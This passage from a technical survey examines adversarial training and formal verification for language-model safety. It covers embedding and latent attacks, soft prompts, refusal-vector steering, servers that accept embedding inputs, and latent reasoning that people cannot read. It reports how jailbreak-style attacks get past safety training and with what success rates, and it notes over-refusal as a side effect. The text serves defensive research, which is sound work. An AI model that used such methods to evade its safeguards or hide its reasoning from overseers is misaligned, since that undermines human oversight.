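is above 0.8. An attacker who starts at 0 and follows the gradient moves right, because the score rises in that direction, and stops at the edge of the permitted interval from −1 to 1. The score there is only 0.5, so the model seems robust. But at −1, which is a real token, the score is 0.9. A sound verifier could never certify that the score stays below 0.8 on this interval.

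Developers train chatbots to resist harmful input vectors, hoping this will also make them resist harmful text. It often works to some extent, but the evidence comes from tests, which don't cover every input.

### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training repeatedly looks for inputs that make the current model fail and trains the model to handle them correctly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced a version for chatbots that searches embedding space instead of text. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_r$. If $E(x)$ contains the embeddings of the request, the inner search looks for the perturbation

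$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \log p_\theta\big(y_h \mid E(x) + \delta\big)$$

which makes the harmful answer as probable as possible while moving the vector at each position $i$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The search takes ten gradient steps, so it finds a strong perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. The outer step then changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\log p_\theta\big(y_h \mid E(x) + \delta^*\big) - \log p_\theta\big(y_r \mid E(x) + \delta^*\big)$$

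Each round of training makes the harmful answer less likely at the perturbed input and the refusal more likely. The changed model has different weak points, so the next round needs a new search. Training also includes ordinary questions with good answers, since a model could otherwise minimize this loss by refusing everything.

Searching embeddings takes little compute because it can follow gradients, as soft-prompt training does, instead of testing token replacements one by one. An earlier method that trained on harmful text with optimized suffixes needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to produce one example, while the embedding search needed 10 of each. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the earlier method used 299 times as much compute over the whole training run.

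They tested the method on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights, using 40 harmful requests and several text attacks. In one attack, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. This attack succeeded 10% of the time on the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr after training with the method, compared with 40% after training on text suffixes. It still often worked on two of the other models. One variant of the method made the small model Phi-3-mini resist every attack in the main tests. Fine-tuning another model the same way but without perturbations didn't improve its robustness, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain.

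They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks, and suggest using embedding attacks in evaluations as a substitute that takes less compute. The evidence for such general use is weak, because all the models were variants of Gemma and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size gives with only four data points.

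Rephrasing requests exposed a simpler weakness. The training requests were mostly commands, and the trained models tended to refuse commands but answer polite questions. The suffix-trained model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Rephrasing harmful requests as polite questions had the same effect on this model.

### How far a small ball reaches

Xhonneux and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. A ball of that radius contains little text. Suppose, for example, that each word is one token, every token embedding has length 1, and the embeddings of different words are at right angles. Any two different words are then √2, or about 1.41, apart. The table shows what lies within 0.1 of "Tell me a story".

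| Input | Largest distance at any position | Inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Tell me a story | 0 | Yes |
| The same sentence with every vector moved by 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes, but it isn't text |
| Give me a story | 1.41 | No |
| Please tell me a story | None, because it has five positions instead of four | No |

The only text in this ball is the original sentence, so a proof for the ball would cover no more text than a single run of the model does. Real embeddings are less regular, and related words can be closer together, but a paraphrase usually changes several words and often the sentence's length.

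A larger radius doesn't solve the problem. In this example, a ball of radius 1.5 contains "Give me a story", but it also contains every other sequence of four tokens. If the original request were harmful, the rule "refuse everywhere in the ball" would also apply to harmless requests of the same length. The ball would still leave out the five-word paraphrase.

Texts with an added suffix are also outside the ball, yet training on the ball makes suffix attacks less successful, because training changes weights that the model uses for all inputs. Its effects can therefore extend well beyond the region searched. How far they extend has to be tested empirically, since robustness throughout the region doesn't logically imply robustness for texts outside it.

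### A theory for a much simpler model

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer what they call the first theoretical explanation of this effect. They study a linear transformer, which has no softmax, on a task where the prompt contains $N$ numerical examples and the model predicts the value for a new case. An attacker may move $M$ of the examples by up to $\rho$ each. After training with perturbations of size $\varepsilon$ in embedding space, the expected error under this attack is at most of the order of

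$$\frac{\big(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + \text{constant}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a fixed embedding matrix, a larger training radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound, even though the attacker changes the inputs and not their embeddings.

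Applying this theorem to a chatbot requires substantial further assumptions. Its inputs are vectors that an attacker can move by any small amount, so it does not cover the step from continuous vectors to isolated tokens. The constant doesn't shrink as the radius grows, and the radius may also affect the embedding matrix that training produces. The effect can also be tiny. If every singular value is 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the first term by about six parts in a million.

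Fu and Wang also trained six real chatbots with a radius of 0.05. On Mistral-7B, embedding training cut the success rate of a suffix attack from 74.6% to 7.4%. It also made the model far less useful. An automatic judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before this training and 16% of the time after it.

Fu and Wang used the theory to design a penalty that makes the singular values more equal. The penalty recovered much of the lost usefulness on the chatbot Vicuna, where the judge's preference rose from 37% to 65%, but on a Llama 3 model the preference fell from 46% to 30%. Changing the penalty's strength made little difference, which they attribute to the optimizer. These experiments therefore support embedding training as a defence more clearly than they support the theory's explanation of why it works.

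### Centring the search on rewritten text

Since a small ball around a plain request misses its paraphrases, one remedy is to put balls around the paraphrases too. *MIXAT* (2025) does this by first rewriting a harmful request and then searching for a perturbation of the rewritten text. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ contains the rewritings of a request $x$, the search covers

$$\{\,E(x') + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

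A language model rewrites the requests using 40 persuasion strategies. Half of the training batches start from rewritten requests and half from plain ones, because models trained on too few plain requests could become worse at refusing them.

The next table compares this mixture with training on embeddings alone or rewritten text alone. The attack columns give the percentage of 40 harmful requests on which an attack succeeded. "Any test" counts a request if the model complied with it in plain form or under any of six attacks. The last column gives the percentage of 250 harmless requests, chosen to provoke needless refusals, that the model answered.

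| Model | Training | Repeated rewriting | Added suffix | Any test | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| | Embeddings only | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| | Rewritten text only | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| | Mixed | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 67.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| | Embeddings only | 70.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
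| | Rewritten text only | 22.5 | 52.5 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| | Mixed | 2.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

Training on embeddings alone protected both models well against suffixes but didn't protect Llama3-8B against rewriting at all. Training on rewritten text alone left models vulnerable to suffixes. Training on a mixture of the two did much better on the combined measure, including on two larger Qwen models. On the Qwen model with 32 billion weights, at least one attack succeeded for 7.5% of requests after mixed training, compared with 82.5% after embedding training and 100% after text training.

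Training on both kinds of examples does not fully explain the mixture's success. The researchers also trained models on rewritten texts and perturbed plain requests as separate examples, without perturbing the rewritten texts. At least one test succeeded for 22.5% of requests on the resulting Zephyr model and 37.5% on the Llama3-8B model. But there were only 40 requests, so the difference from the mixed method is three requests on one model and five on the other.

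Mixed training made Llama3-8B much less useful. It answered only 40% of the harmless requests afterward, so some of its robustness comes from refusing too much. The paper's summary gives the combined success rate as below 20%, but the rate for this model is 25%.

### Conflicting results in 2026

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, made embedding training concentrate on the examples a model handles worst. Ordinary training weights every example equally. Their method weights an example with loss $\ell$ in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where a small $\tau$ puts more emphasis on high-loss examples. With losses of 1, 1 and 3 and $\tau = 1$, the third example gets 79% of the weight.

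Adding this to mixed training on Zephyr reduced the average success rate across four types of test from 1.25% to zero. On Llama3-8B, a version based on embedding training alone also reached zero, but the model then properly handled only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests.

These figures seem to conflict with the finding in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) that existing methods left models highly vulnerable to natural-sounding prompts. The researchers generated these prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can take a harmful answer and write a prompt that might have led to it. They used the prompts both to test models and to train their own, keeping the 16 most effective of 1,000 for each harmful behaviour.

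The table shows their results, in percent, for Llama3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours. Latent training perturbs the model's activations instead of its input vectors. The mixed method here also includes some suffix attacks. "Any test" covers five types of test.

| Training | Added suffix | Natural prompts | Any test | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embeddings only | 4 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
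| Latent | 9 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Mixed | 4 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Natural prompts only | 20 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Natural prompts with embedding perturbations | 8 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues distinguish two reasons why adversarial training can fail. The search may miss the worst perturbation near a training prompt, or the training prompts may leave out large parts of ordinary language. Training on natural prompts alone helped with the second problem but left the model open to an attack that tries many random alterations. Adding embedding perturbations addressed both problems.

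Searching embedding space more widely evidently doesn't make up for missing prompts. The perturbations in these experiments were limited only by the number of search steps, not by size, but embedding training alone still failed on 88% of the behaviours. The effectiveness of the added prompts also mattered. At equal rates of compliance with harmless requests, a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of natural-prompt attacks, compared with 39% for one trained on the 16 least effective.

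The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the training prompts and the hardest test prompts come from the same kind of generator. Natural prompts from a new source might well succeed more than 32% of the time.

Most of the apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues comes from the choice of tests. They used four types, which were plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, suffixes and one automated prompt search, but neither of the rewriting attacks that most often defeated embedding training in *MIXAT*. *MIXAT* reports results for the embedding-trained Zephyr model that average to a 3.75% failure rate on the same four types. Across all seven of the paper's tests, however, the model failed at least one on 70% of requests. Averaging also hides failures that affect different requests. If four attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the requests, the average is 10%, but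 an attacker who can try all four succeeds on 40%.

Other disagreements are harder to explain. Xhonneux and colleagues reported a 10% success rate for the repeated-rewriting attack on their Zephyr model, while *MIXAT* reports 42.5% on the publicly released version. Differences in the attack's settings or the selection of requests may explain the gap. Chance also matters with only 40 requests. If an attack fails on all of them and they are a random sample, its true success rate could still be around 7%.

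Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues also prove a theorem about their training method. If the worst loss near any prompt is at most $M$, and the generator's prompts differ from natural ones by at most $\eta$ on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, then the average worst-case losses over the two sets differ by at most $2M\eta$. Because the theorem bounds only an average, the model could still fail completely on some rare prompts. The theorem also doesn't show that the search finds the worst loss near any prompt.

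### Resisting text but not steering

Latent adversarial training applies the same inner search and outer update to a model's activations. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) argues that activations represent concepts more abstractly than inputs do, so training there may change behaviour more persistently. The paper uses the method to make models respond consistently to statements about personality. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent training more efficient, but it tests only classifiers and leaves models that write free text for later work.

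Mishra and colleagues compared a latent-trained version of Llama-3-8B with the untreated model on 572 harmful requests, using a simple text-based attack and activation steering with a refusal vector. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse.

| Model | No attack | Text-side attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

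The training stopped this text attack completely but had little effect on steering. So a model can resist a text attack on every request in a large test and still be easy to control through internal changes. The training used internal perturbations, but steering, a different kind of internal change, still worked. Resisting the perturbations used in training therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to others, even in the same domain.

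The scores come from substring matching for refusal phrases. As in the soft-prompt tests by Schwinn and colleagues, a useless answer can count as a successful attack, so the 91% may be too high. The method can also count a successful attack as a failure, when an answer contains a refusal phrase but goes on to help.

Steering changes activations inside the network, not input embeddings, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how the model responds to soft prompts. It is also little evidence of how the model responds to text, since almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state, though some prompt might have a similar effect.

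The 0% on the text side is good evidence about that one attack. If the requests are a random sample of similar ones, the attack probably succeeds on fewer than about 0.5% of such requests. But the result doesn't extend to other attacks. In *MIXAT*, at least one test succeeded on 40% of requests against a publicly released latent-trained Llama3-8B, and on 67.5% against a version the researchers trained with the public code. With the natural prompts of Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, the figure for latent training on this model was 94%.

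Attacks in the two domains also differ in how well they transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors to override one model's safety training, then tested them on other models with vectors of the same length. The soft prompts didn't work on those models, although earlier research found that text attacks often transfer. A likely reason is that each model converts text into vectors with its own embedding table, whereas a soft prompt supplies vectors suited only to the model it was optimized for. A soft prompt that succeeds on an open-weight model is therefore poor evidence that the same vectors would work on another model, but a successful text attack is a better reason to test the same text on other models.

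## Which domain a safety certificate should cover

A model can refuse every request in a large text test and still comply when somebody changes its input vectors or activations. Anyone who commissions a safety certificate therefore has to decide which inputs it covers. Verification tools are better suited to regions of embedding space, but most people use chatbots through text, which is a reason to cover token sequences. Public release of the weights is a separate reason to include vectors, because anyone with the weights can change the vectors directly.

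### The argument for embedding regions

The case for certifying a region of embedding space has three premises:

1. The region contains the embeddings of every token sequence that matters.
2. Verifiers can prove the claim for the region.
3. A sound proof for the region covers every token sequence in it.

Casadio and colleagues accept that verifying one region of embedding space gives no guarantee about the whole space, but they value the "guarantees about the behaviour of the network over a large set of unseen inputs" that it does give. Testing a list of sentences, however long, can't provide such guarantees.

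However, it is hard to find a region that contains all the relevant text and is easy to verify. In tests by Casadio and colleagues, the regions easiest to verify contained the fewest new sentences. A region for a whole chatbot would have to contain every message up to the length limit.

The main objection to certifying a claim over a region of embedding space is that the claim may be true of every token sequence in the region but false at other points, so no verifier could prove it for the whole region. Many restrictions on the output fail when the domain is all of embedding space, because unrestricted input vectors can produce any output vectors in a single pass, as Jiang and Haghtalab proved.

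Those who favor certifying regions of embedding space can reply that a certificate need not cover the whole space. The theorem relies on vectors that may lie far outside the convex hull of the token embeddings, so a proof for the hull remains possible. If the verifier finds a violation in the hull that corresponds to no text, it can split the token list into groups and exclude the space between the groups.

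This reply works if the claim holds by a wide margin. Suppose that each of ten positions permits 1,000 tokens and that the verifier has to split the tokens at each position into ten groups. It then has 10¹⁰ regions to check instead of 10³⁰ sequences, but at one second per region, checking them would still take over 300 years.

The argument supports using regions as a method of proof better than it supports making them the domain of the claim. A verifier can work with a region while the certificate covers only text. If the proof for the region fails, someone who wanted a guarantee about text can try another method, such as the one used by Gross and colleagues, who let a few simple token sequences stand for many others and didn't need embeddings that no token sequence can produce. If the proof succeeds, the certificate might as well state the larger claim, which could remain useful if the product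 later accepts other inputs.

### The argument for token sequences

The argument for token sequences starts from what users can do:

1. Users of a text-only service can send only text, which reaches the network as token sequences.
2. A certificate for the service has to cover what its users can send.
3. A requirement such as "refuse harmful requests" has a clear meaning for text, but not for arbitrary vectors.

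Mishra and colleagues stress that for most users of language models, "the only available control channel is text". They conclude that successful attacks on a model's internals "do not automatically imply corresponding risks in closed-weight deployments", and they want evaluations to measure control through text separately from control through internals. Their theorem covers only exact internal states, but the argument for choosing token sequences as the domain depends only on the fact that users can't send anything else.

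The tools an auditor should have are a separate matter from the domain a certificate should cover. Mishra and colleagues also describe two pieces of work on those tools. Casper et al. argue that auditors need more than text access to examine a model rigorously. Che et al. treat text-only tests as a lower bound on what can go wrong, and their attacks on activations and weights expose failures more reliably. Even to prove a claim about text, a verifier has to read the weights. An auditor who makes a model misbehave by changing its activations has a good reason to look for a text with the same effect, but refutes a claim about text only by finding one.

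Meaning is a weaker reason than it seems for choosing token sequences over embedding vectors, because nearly all token sequences are gibberish. Nobody can say whether a random token sequence or a random vector is a harmful request. Restricting the domain to readable text would solve this but exclude the gibberish suffixes that attackers have used successfully. A certificate for all token sequences therefore needs a specification that concerns only the model's output, and such a specification also makes sense for vectors.

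The more serious objection is that many deployed models receive inputs other than text.

### Images and audio

A model that accepts images usually has an encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors for the language model. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a system that puts these vectors first in the input sequence, followed by the embeddings of the user's question. The image vectors don't come from the token table, so a certificate for all token sequences doesn't cover a message that includes a picture. Audio raises the same problem. Casadio and colleagues, who study written sentences, note that raw audio can be treated as continuous.

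An image encoder reaches only part of embedding space. Suppose it takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and produces 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A picture is then 150,528 numbers, and the encoder's output is 1,048,576. The smooth and piecewise-linear operations in an encoder can't raise the dimension of the set of pictures above 150,528, so the set of outputs has zero volume in the larger space. The number of possible pictures is also finite, about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ with 256 brightness levels per colour.

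A certificate that allowed any vectors at the image positions would therefore cover far more than pictures can cause, and the claim could fail because of vectors that no picture produces. It makes more sense to treat the encoder as part of the network and use the pictures themselves as the domain:

$$\{(I, u) : I \in [0,1]^{150528},\ u \in U\}$$

Here $I$ is the picture, with each colour value scaled between 0 and 1, and $U$ contains the permitted texts. A continuous relaxation is much more natural for pictures than for words, because a value between two permitted pixel values is a slightly different shade.

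The embeddings that images can produce may be unsafe. Schwinn and colleagues cite Carlini et al., who found it difficult to attack a model through its text input but easier through its vision component. Jiang and Haghtalab describe attacks that write a harmful request in an image, which gets it past a filter that would have rejected the same words as text. They also point out that many models use the public encoders CLIP or BLIP, which attackers can use to improve their attacks without access to the whole model.

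### Servers that accept embeddings

Some servers let users skip the token table. In vLLM, software for running language models on a server, the operator can switch on a feature that lets a request contain a list of vectors in place of text. According to its documentation, *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a model is "not limited to processing only the embeddings corresponding to its token vocabulary".

The domain depends on which of two request formats the operator allows. In the completions format, the server adds no chat template, so the sender has to provide vectors for the whole prompt, including any operator instructions and turn markers. The domain is every list of vectors up to the length limit. In the chat format, the server wraps its template around the message containing the sender's vectors. The turn markers remain ordinary tokens, and the sender can choose vectors only for positions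 within the message.

Companies offer this feature partly for privacy. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a proxy that converts a user's text into vectors before it reaches the model's server, and an AWS marketplace listing offers a commercial one. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* (2026) mentions another use, in which an image encoder or document-retrieval system has already produced the vectors.

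A server could compare every vector with the token table and reject those that don't match, which would reduce the domain to token sequences again. But a match also identifies the token, so anyone with access to the server could read the text. A proxy meant to hide the text from the server has to send vectors from which the tokens are harder to recover. NVIDIA's *prompt embeddings*, a guide to separate server software called Dynamo, lists checks on the encoding and size of the data. After these checks, the vectors bypass the embedding layer.

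vLLM's documentation advises operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* records a worse problem in some earlier versions, where a maliciously constructed file of embeddings could crash the server and potentially let an attacker run code on it. A certificate for the network's mathematical function covers neither danger.

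Tuned soft prompts can enter a deployed model by the same route, and a certificate for token sequences doesn't cover them. If the operator puts one chosen soft prompt in front of every message, the domain only has to include one additional list of known vectors. If customers can upload their own soft prompts, the domain has to include any vectors at those positions.

### Models that feed vectors back to themselves

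A chatbot ordinarily reasons in text, so each of its reasoning steps enters the network as a token. In continuous reasoning, also called latent reasoning, the model skips the choice of a token and turns its last internal state directly into the next input vector. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form:

$$h_t = F\big(E(x),\, e_1, \dots, e_t\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

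Here $E(x)$ contains the embeddings of the prompt, $F$ computes the final state $h_t$ at the last position, and $g$ converts that state into the next input. In some systems $g$ leaves the state unchanged, and in others it is a learned function. After several steps, the model goes back to writing tokens.

*The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that the network treats the vector as the embedding of a real word, "except no word was ever selected". According to *Tyler* (2026), these vectors are inputs to later steps, but the user can't see them. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes this as a safety concern because the vectors "have no inherent textual interpretation", so people can't read the model's reasoning.

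The function $g$ determines which vectors a certificate has to cover. If $g$ returns an average of the token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, the result lies in their convex hull, and a proof for the hull covers it. In Coconut, an early system of this kind, $g$ instead returns the previous state unchanged. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) points out that such states are not among the input embeddings the model was trained on, so a proof for the hull may not cover them.

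Even then, the certificate doesn't have to cover all of embedding space. If the model normalizes each state of $d$ numbers before feeding it back, using the common method called layer normalization, the vector $z$ satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\frac{z_i - \beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2 = d$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights and no $\gamma_i$ is zero. All possible vectors then lie on the surface of one ellipsoid, whatever the prompt was. A verifier can use this bounded region without knowing which of its points the model can actually produce.

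*Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can reason coherently with input vectors that don't match any token's embedding. It argues that because the network is continuous, a small change in the input should lead to a nearby state. But continuity doesn't determine how small the change has to be, and soft prompts very close to ordinary text have made models perform unrelated tasks.

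Some existing models can reason in continuous steps without retraining. *LaTER* (2026) runs strong reasoning models this way for several steps, then switches them to text. The same weights can therefore have two input domains, depending on the software that runs them. LaTER also converts each continuous state into its most probable token, but only to monitor the process and decide when to stop. A log of these tokens doesn't record the network's inputs, because the tokens are never fed into the network.

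Recent reports about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, concern a different technique. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays an anonymous source's claim that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which runs some layers repeatedly within a single pass. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he didn't deny that the model uses recurrence.

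Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates the technique with a four-layer network. If the data pass through the second and third layers three times, they go through eight layers in total. The model still writes a token at the end and starts the next pass from it. Repeating layers makes the network deeper, and therefore harder to verify, but adds no new inputs. If the source is right, the reasoning steps Astra reads back are still tokens.

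### When the weights are public

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on any vectors. One could argue from this that a certificate for such a model has to cover embedding space:

1. People with the weights can feed the model any vectors.
2. Some of them will use vectors to cause harm.
3. A certificate should cover every input that an attacker can use.

People who can feed arbitrary vectors into a model can usually change its weights as well. A certificate applies only to the weights it was proved for, so even one that covers all of embedding space gives no guarantee after they fine-tune the model.

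Schwinn and colleagues describe an attacker with "complete access to the weights and activations", but they still consider embedding attacks a distinct danger because these attacks take so little computation. They optimized a single soft prompt on 130 harmful requests, a quarter of their collection, and tested it on the rest. They compared this attack with fine-tuning the same Llama 2 model to remove its safety training.

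| Method | Iterations | Success rate on the other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 50 | 88.8% |
| Soft prompt | 30 | 88.8% |
| Soft prompt | 90 | 93.6% |

The soft prompt also needed less memory and no examples of harmful answers. Optimizing a separate soft prompt for each request made the model start complying after nine iterations on average.

These results show that an attacker has good reason to try embeddings first. They don't show that blocking this route would protect anyone for long, because the attacker could switch to fine-tuning, which reached almost the same success rate in only 50 iterations. More fine-tuning might have narrowed the remaining gap. The figures also come from one older model with 7 billion weights.

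The efficiency of embedding attacks matters more when the attacker can read the weights but not change them. Suppose a company runs a public model on its own server and accepts embeddings from customers. An attacker can download the same model, optimize a soft prompt on that copy, and send the prompt to the server. This is worthwhile if the server has something the attacker's copy lacks, such as confidential documents or permission to send email. A certificate for embeddings would help here because the attacker can't fine-tune the company's model, though the company could also prevent the attack by no longer accepting embeddings.

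For downloaded copies, measuring what a determined person can do with them is more informative. Mishra and colleagues cite a study by Wallace et al., who fine-tuned open-weight models for misuse in high-risk fields and compared the results with leading models. Such a study gives an estimate instead of a proof, but it covers changes to the weights.

A certificate for token sequences can still be useful to honest users of a public model, such as a business that puts the unchanged model behind a text interface. Each business writes its own instructions and template, so the certificate should cover every token sequence up to a length limit, not only those that fit the developer's template.

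### A rule and four cases

One way to choose the domain is to certify the smallest set that contains every input a user or another system can feed to the deployed model. A smaller set would leave out real inputs, and a larger one could make a true claim about those inputs unprovable. The table applies this rule to four kinds of model.

| Case | Domain under the rule | Provable today | Still uncovered |
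|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only service | Every token sequence that the filter and template let through | Exact answers for a few thousand prompts; accuracy bounds for tiny models; a safety filter's label when an attacker adds a short suffix | What a large chatbot writes in reply to any message |
| Image-and-text model | Every permitted text with every picture, including the encoder in the network | A constant answer near individual pictures, for small vision models | Most pictures, and pictures combined with text in a large model |
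| Downloadable weights | Any vectors, together with any change to the weights | Nothing useful about arbitrary changes; for unchanged weights, the same limited results as for text | Fine-tuned copies, soft prompts and steering |
| Continuous reasoning steps | Every permitted prompt, if the claim is about the whole run; also every vector fed back, if it is about a single step | Bounds for small networks and single attention heads over bounded regions | Long chains of continuous steps in a large model |

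The rule is easiest to apply to the text-only service, but the smallest set isn't always the best choice. A certificate for all token sequences would still hold if the filter or template changed, so the rule is better treated as a minimum. The certificate should also list the settings that enforce its domain, such as a disabled embedding input.

For an image-and-text model, the rule gives a clear domain, but current tools prove little about it. In the vision transformer benchmark of the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN left many cases undecided, even though each covered only a small region. Even a perfect proof would need a specification that applies to any picture, including random noise, which has no more meaning than a random string of tokens.

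The rule fails when the weights can be downloaded, because anyone who has them can alter the network as well as its input. Covering more inputs doesn't fix this. The developer can certify the unchanged model for honest users, but has to treat misuse of altered copies as a separate problem.

When a model reasons continuously, feeding vectors back into the network, the rule must also distinguish what the interface admits from what the network receives. The user may be able to send only text. If the computation involves no randomness, each prompt leads to one fixed series of vectors, and the user can change those vectors only by changing the prompt. The domain of a claim about the final answer is therefore the set of permitted prompts, and the continuous steps are part of the computation. A claim about what the network does at any single step must also cover the vectors that the model feeds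 back.

The claim about the whole run has the simpler domain, but it is harder to prove. If a model with 12 layers takes ten continuous steps before it writes its first token, the proof has to cover 11 passes, or 132 layers, and the bounds get looser along the way. Reasoning in text is somewhat easier to verify, because after each pass the verifier can list the tokens that might rank first and start the next position from their exact embeddings, although the earlier positions keep their loose bounds. With continuous steps, the verifier has to start the next position from the full range of uncertainty in the last one's output.

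A proof about single steps avoids the long chain, but it must cover a region such as the ellipsoid, which contains many vectors that no prompt leads to. The objection to embedding regions applies here too, because the claim may fail at one of those vectors.

### What a claim about a mechanism needs

A researcher who studies a model's weights may want to explain how the model works rather than certify that it is safe. Such an explanation can be correct for the deployed model even if it fails on inputs that are not token embeddings.

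For example, Gross and colleagues trained models to find the largest of four numbers. The models pay more attention to larger numbers, almost regardless of which number comes last. The table of attention scores consists mainly of this pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one. This explanation is very accurate for the 64 tokens.

As a statement about every vector, it is false. An attention score in these models is a product of the vector at the last position with the vector at another position:

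$$\text{score}_i = \frac{(e_q + p_4)\,QK^{\top}(e_{t_i} + p_i)^{\top}}{\sqrt{32}}$$

Here $e$ and $p$ are the token and position vectors, $q$ is the last number, $t_i$ is the number at position $i$, and $Q$ and $K$ are weight matrices. Multiplying the vector at the last position by −1 changes the sign of the scores of the other three positions, so the smallest of those three numbers gets the most attention. In the sequence 10, 29, 30, 12, the model would give 10 about ten billion times as much attention as 29, based on the average scores across the models.

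No token produces that reversed vector, so it doesn't count against the explanation of how the model finds the maximum of the numbers it is given, though it would count against a claim that these weight matrices favour larger numbers whatever the input. The researcher only has to say which claim they mean.

An explanation can also hold despite exceptions that would invalidate a safety certificate. The copying step in these models fails for a few small numbers, yet "the model copies the number it attends to" still explains most of what it does. But a certificate doesn't require any explanation. A huge lookup table with the same outputs would satisfy it equally well, even though it works completely differently.

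An explanation that a safety proof relies on has to meet the stricter standard. Gross and colleagues assume that every part of the model their explanation leaves out takes the most damaging values. They call this a pessimal ablation. The explanation can then be incomplete, as long as the proof accounts for the worst the omitted parts could do on every sequence in the domain.

The right domain is harder to state for a mechanism deep inside a large model. The first layer receives token embeddings, which a researcher can list. The tenth layer receives states produced by the nine layers before it, and although these all come from token sequences, there are far too many to list. Researchers can test the claim on states from a sample of texts, which leaves other states untested, or try to prove it for a region that contains all of those states, which also includes vectors the layer never receives.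 If the operator later switches to continuous reasoning, the first layer also receives vectors that are not in the token table, so researchers have to recheck any explanation they checked only on tokens.
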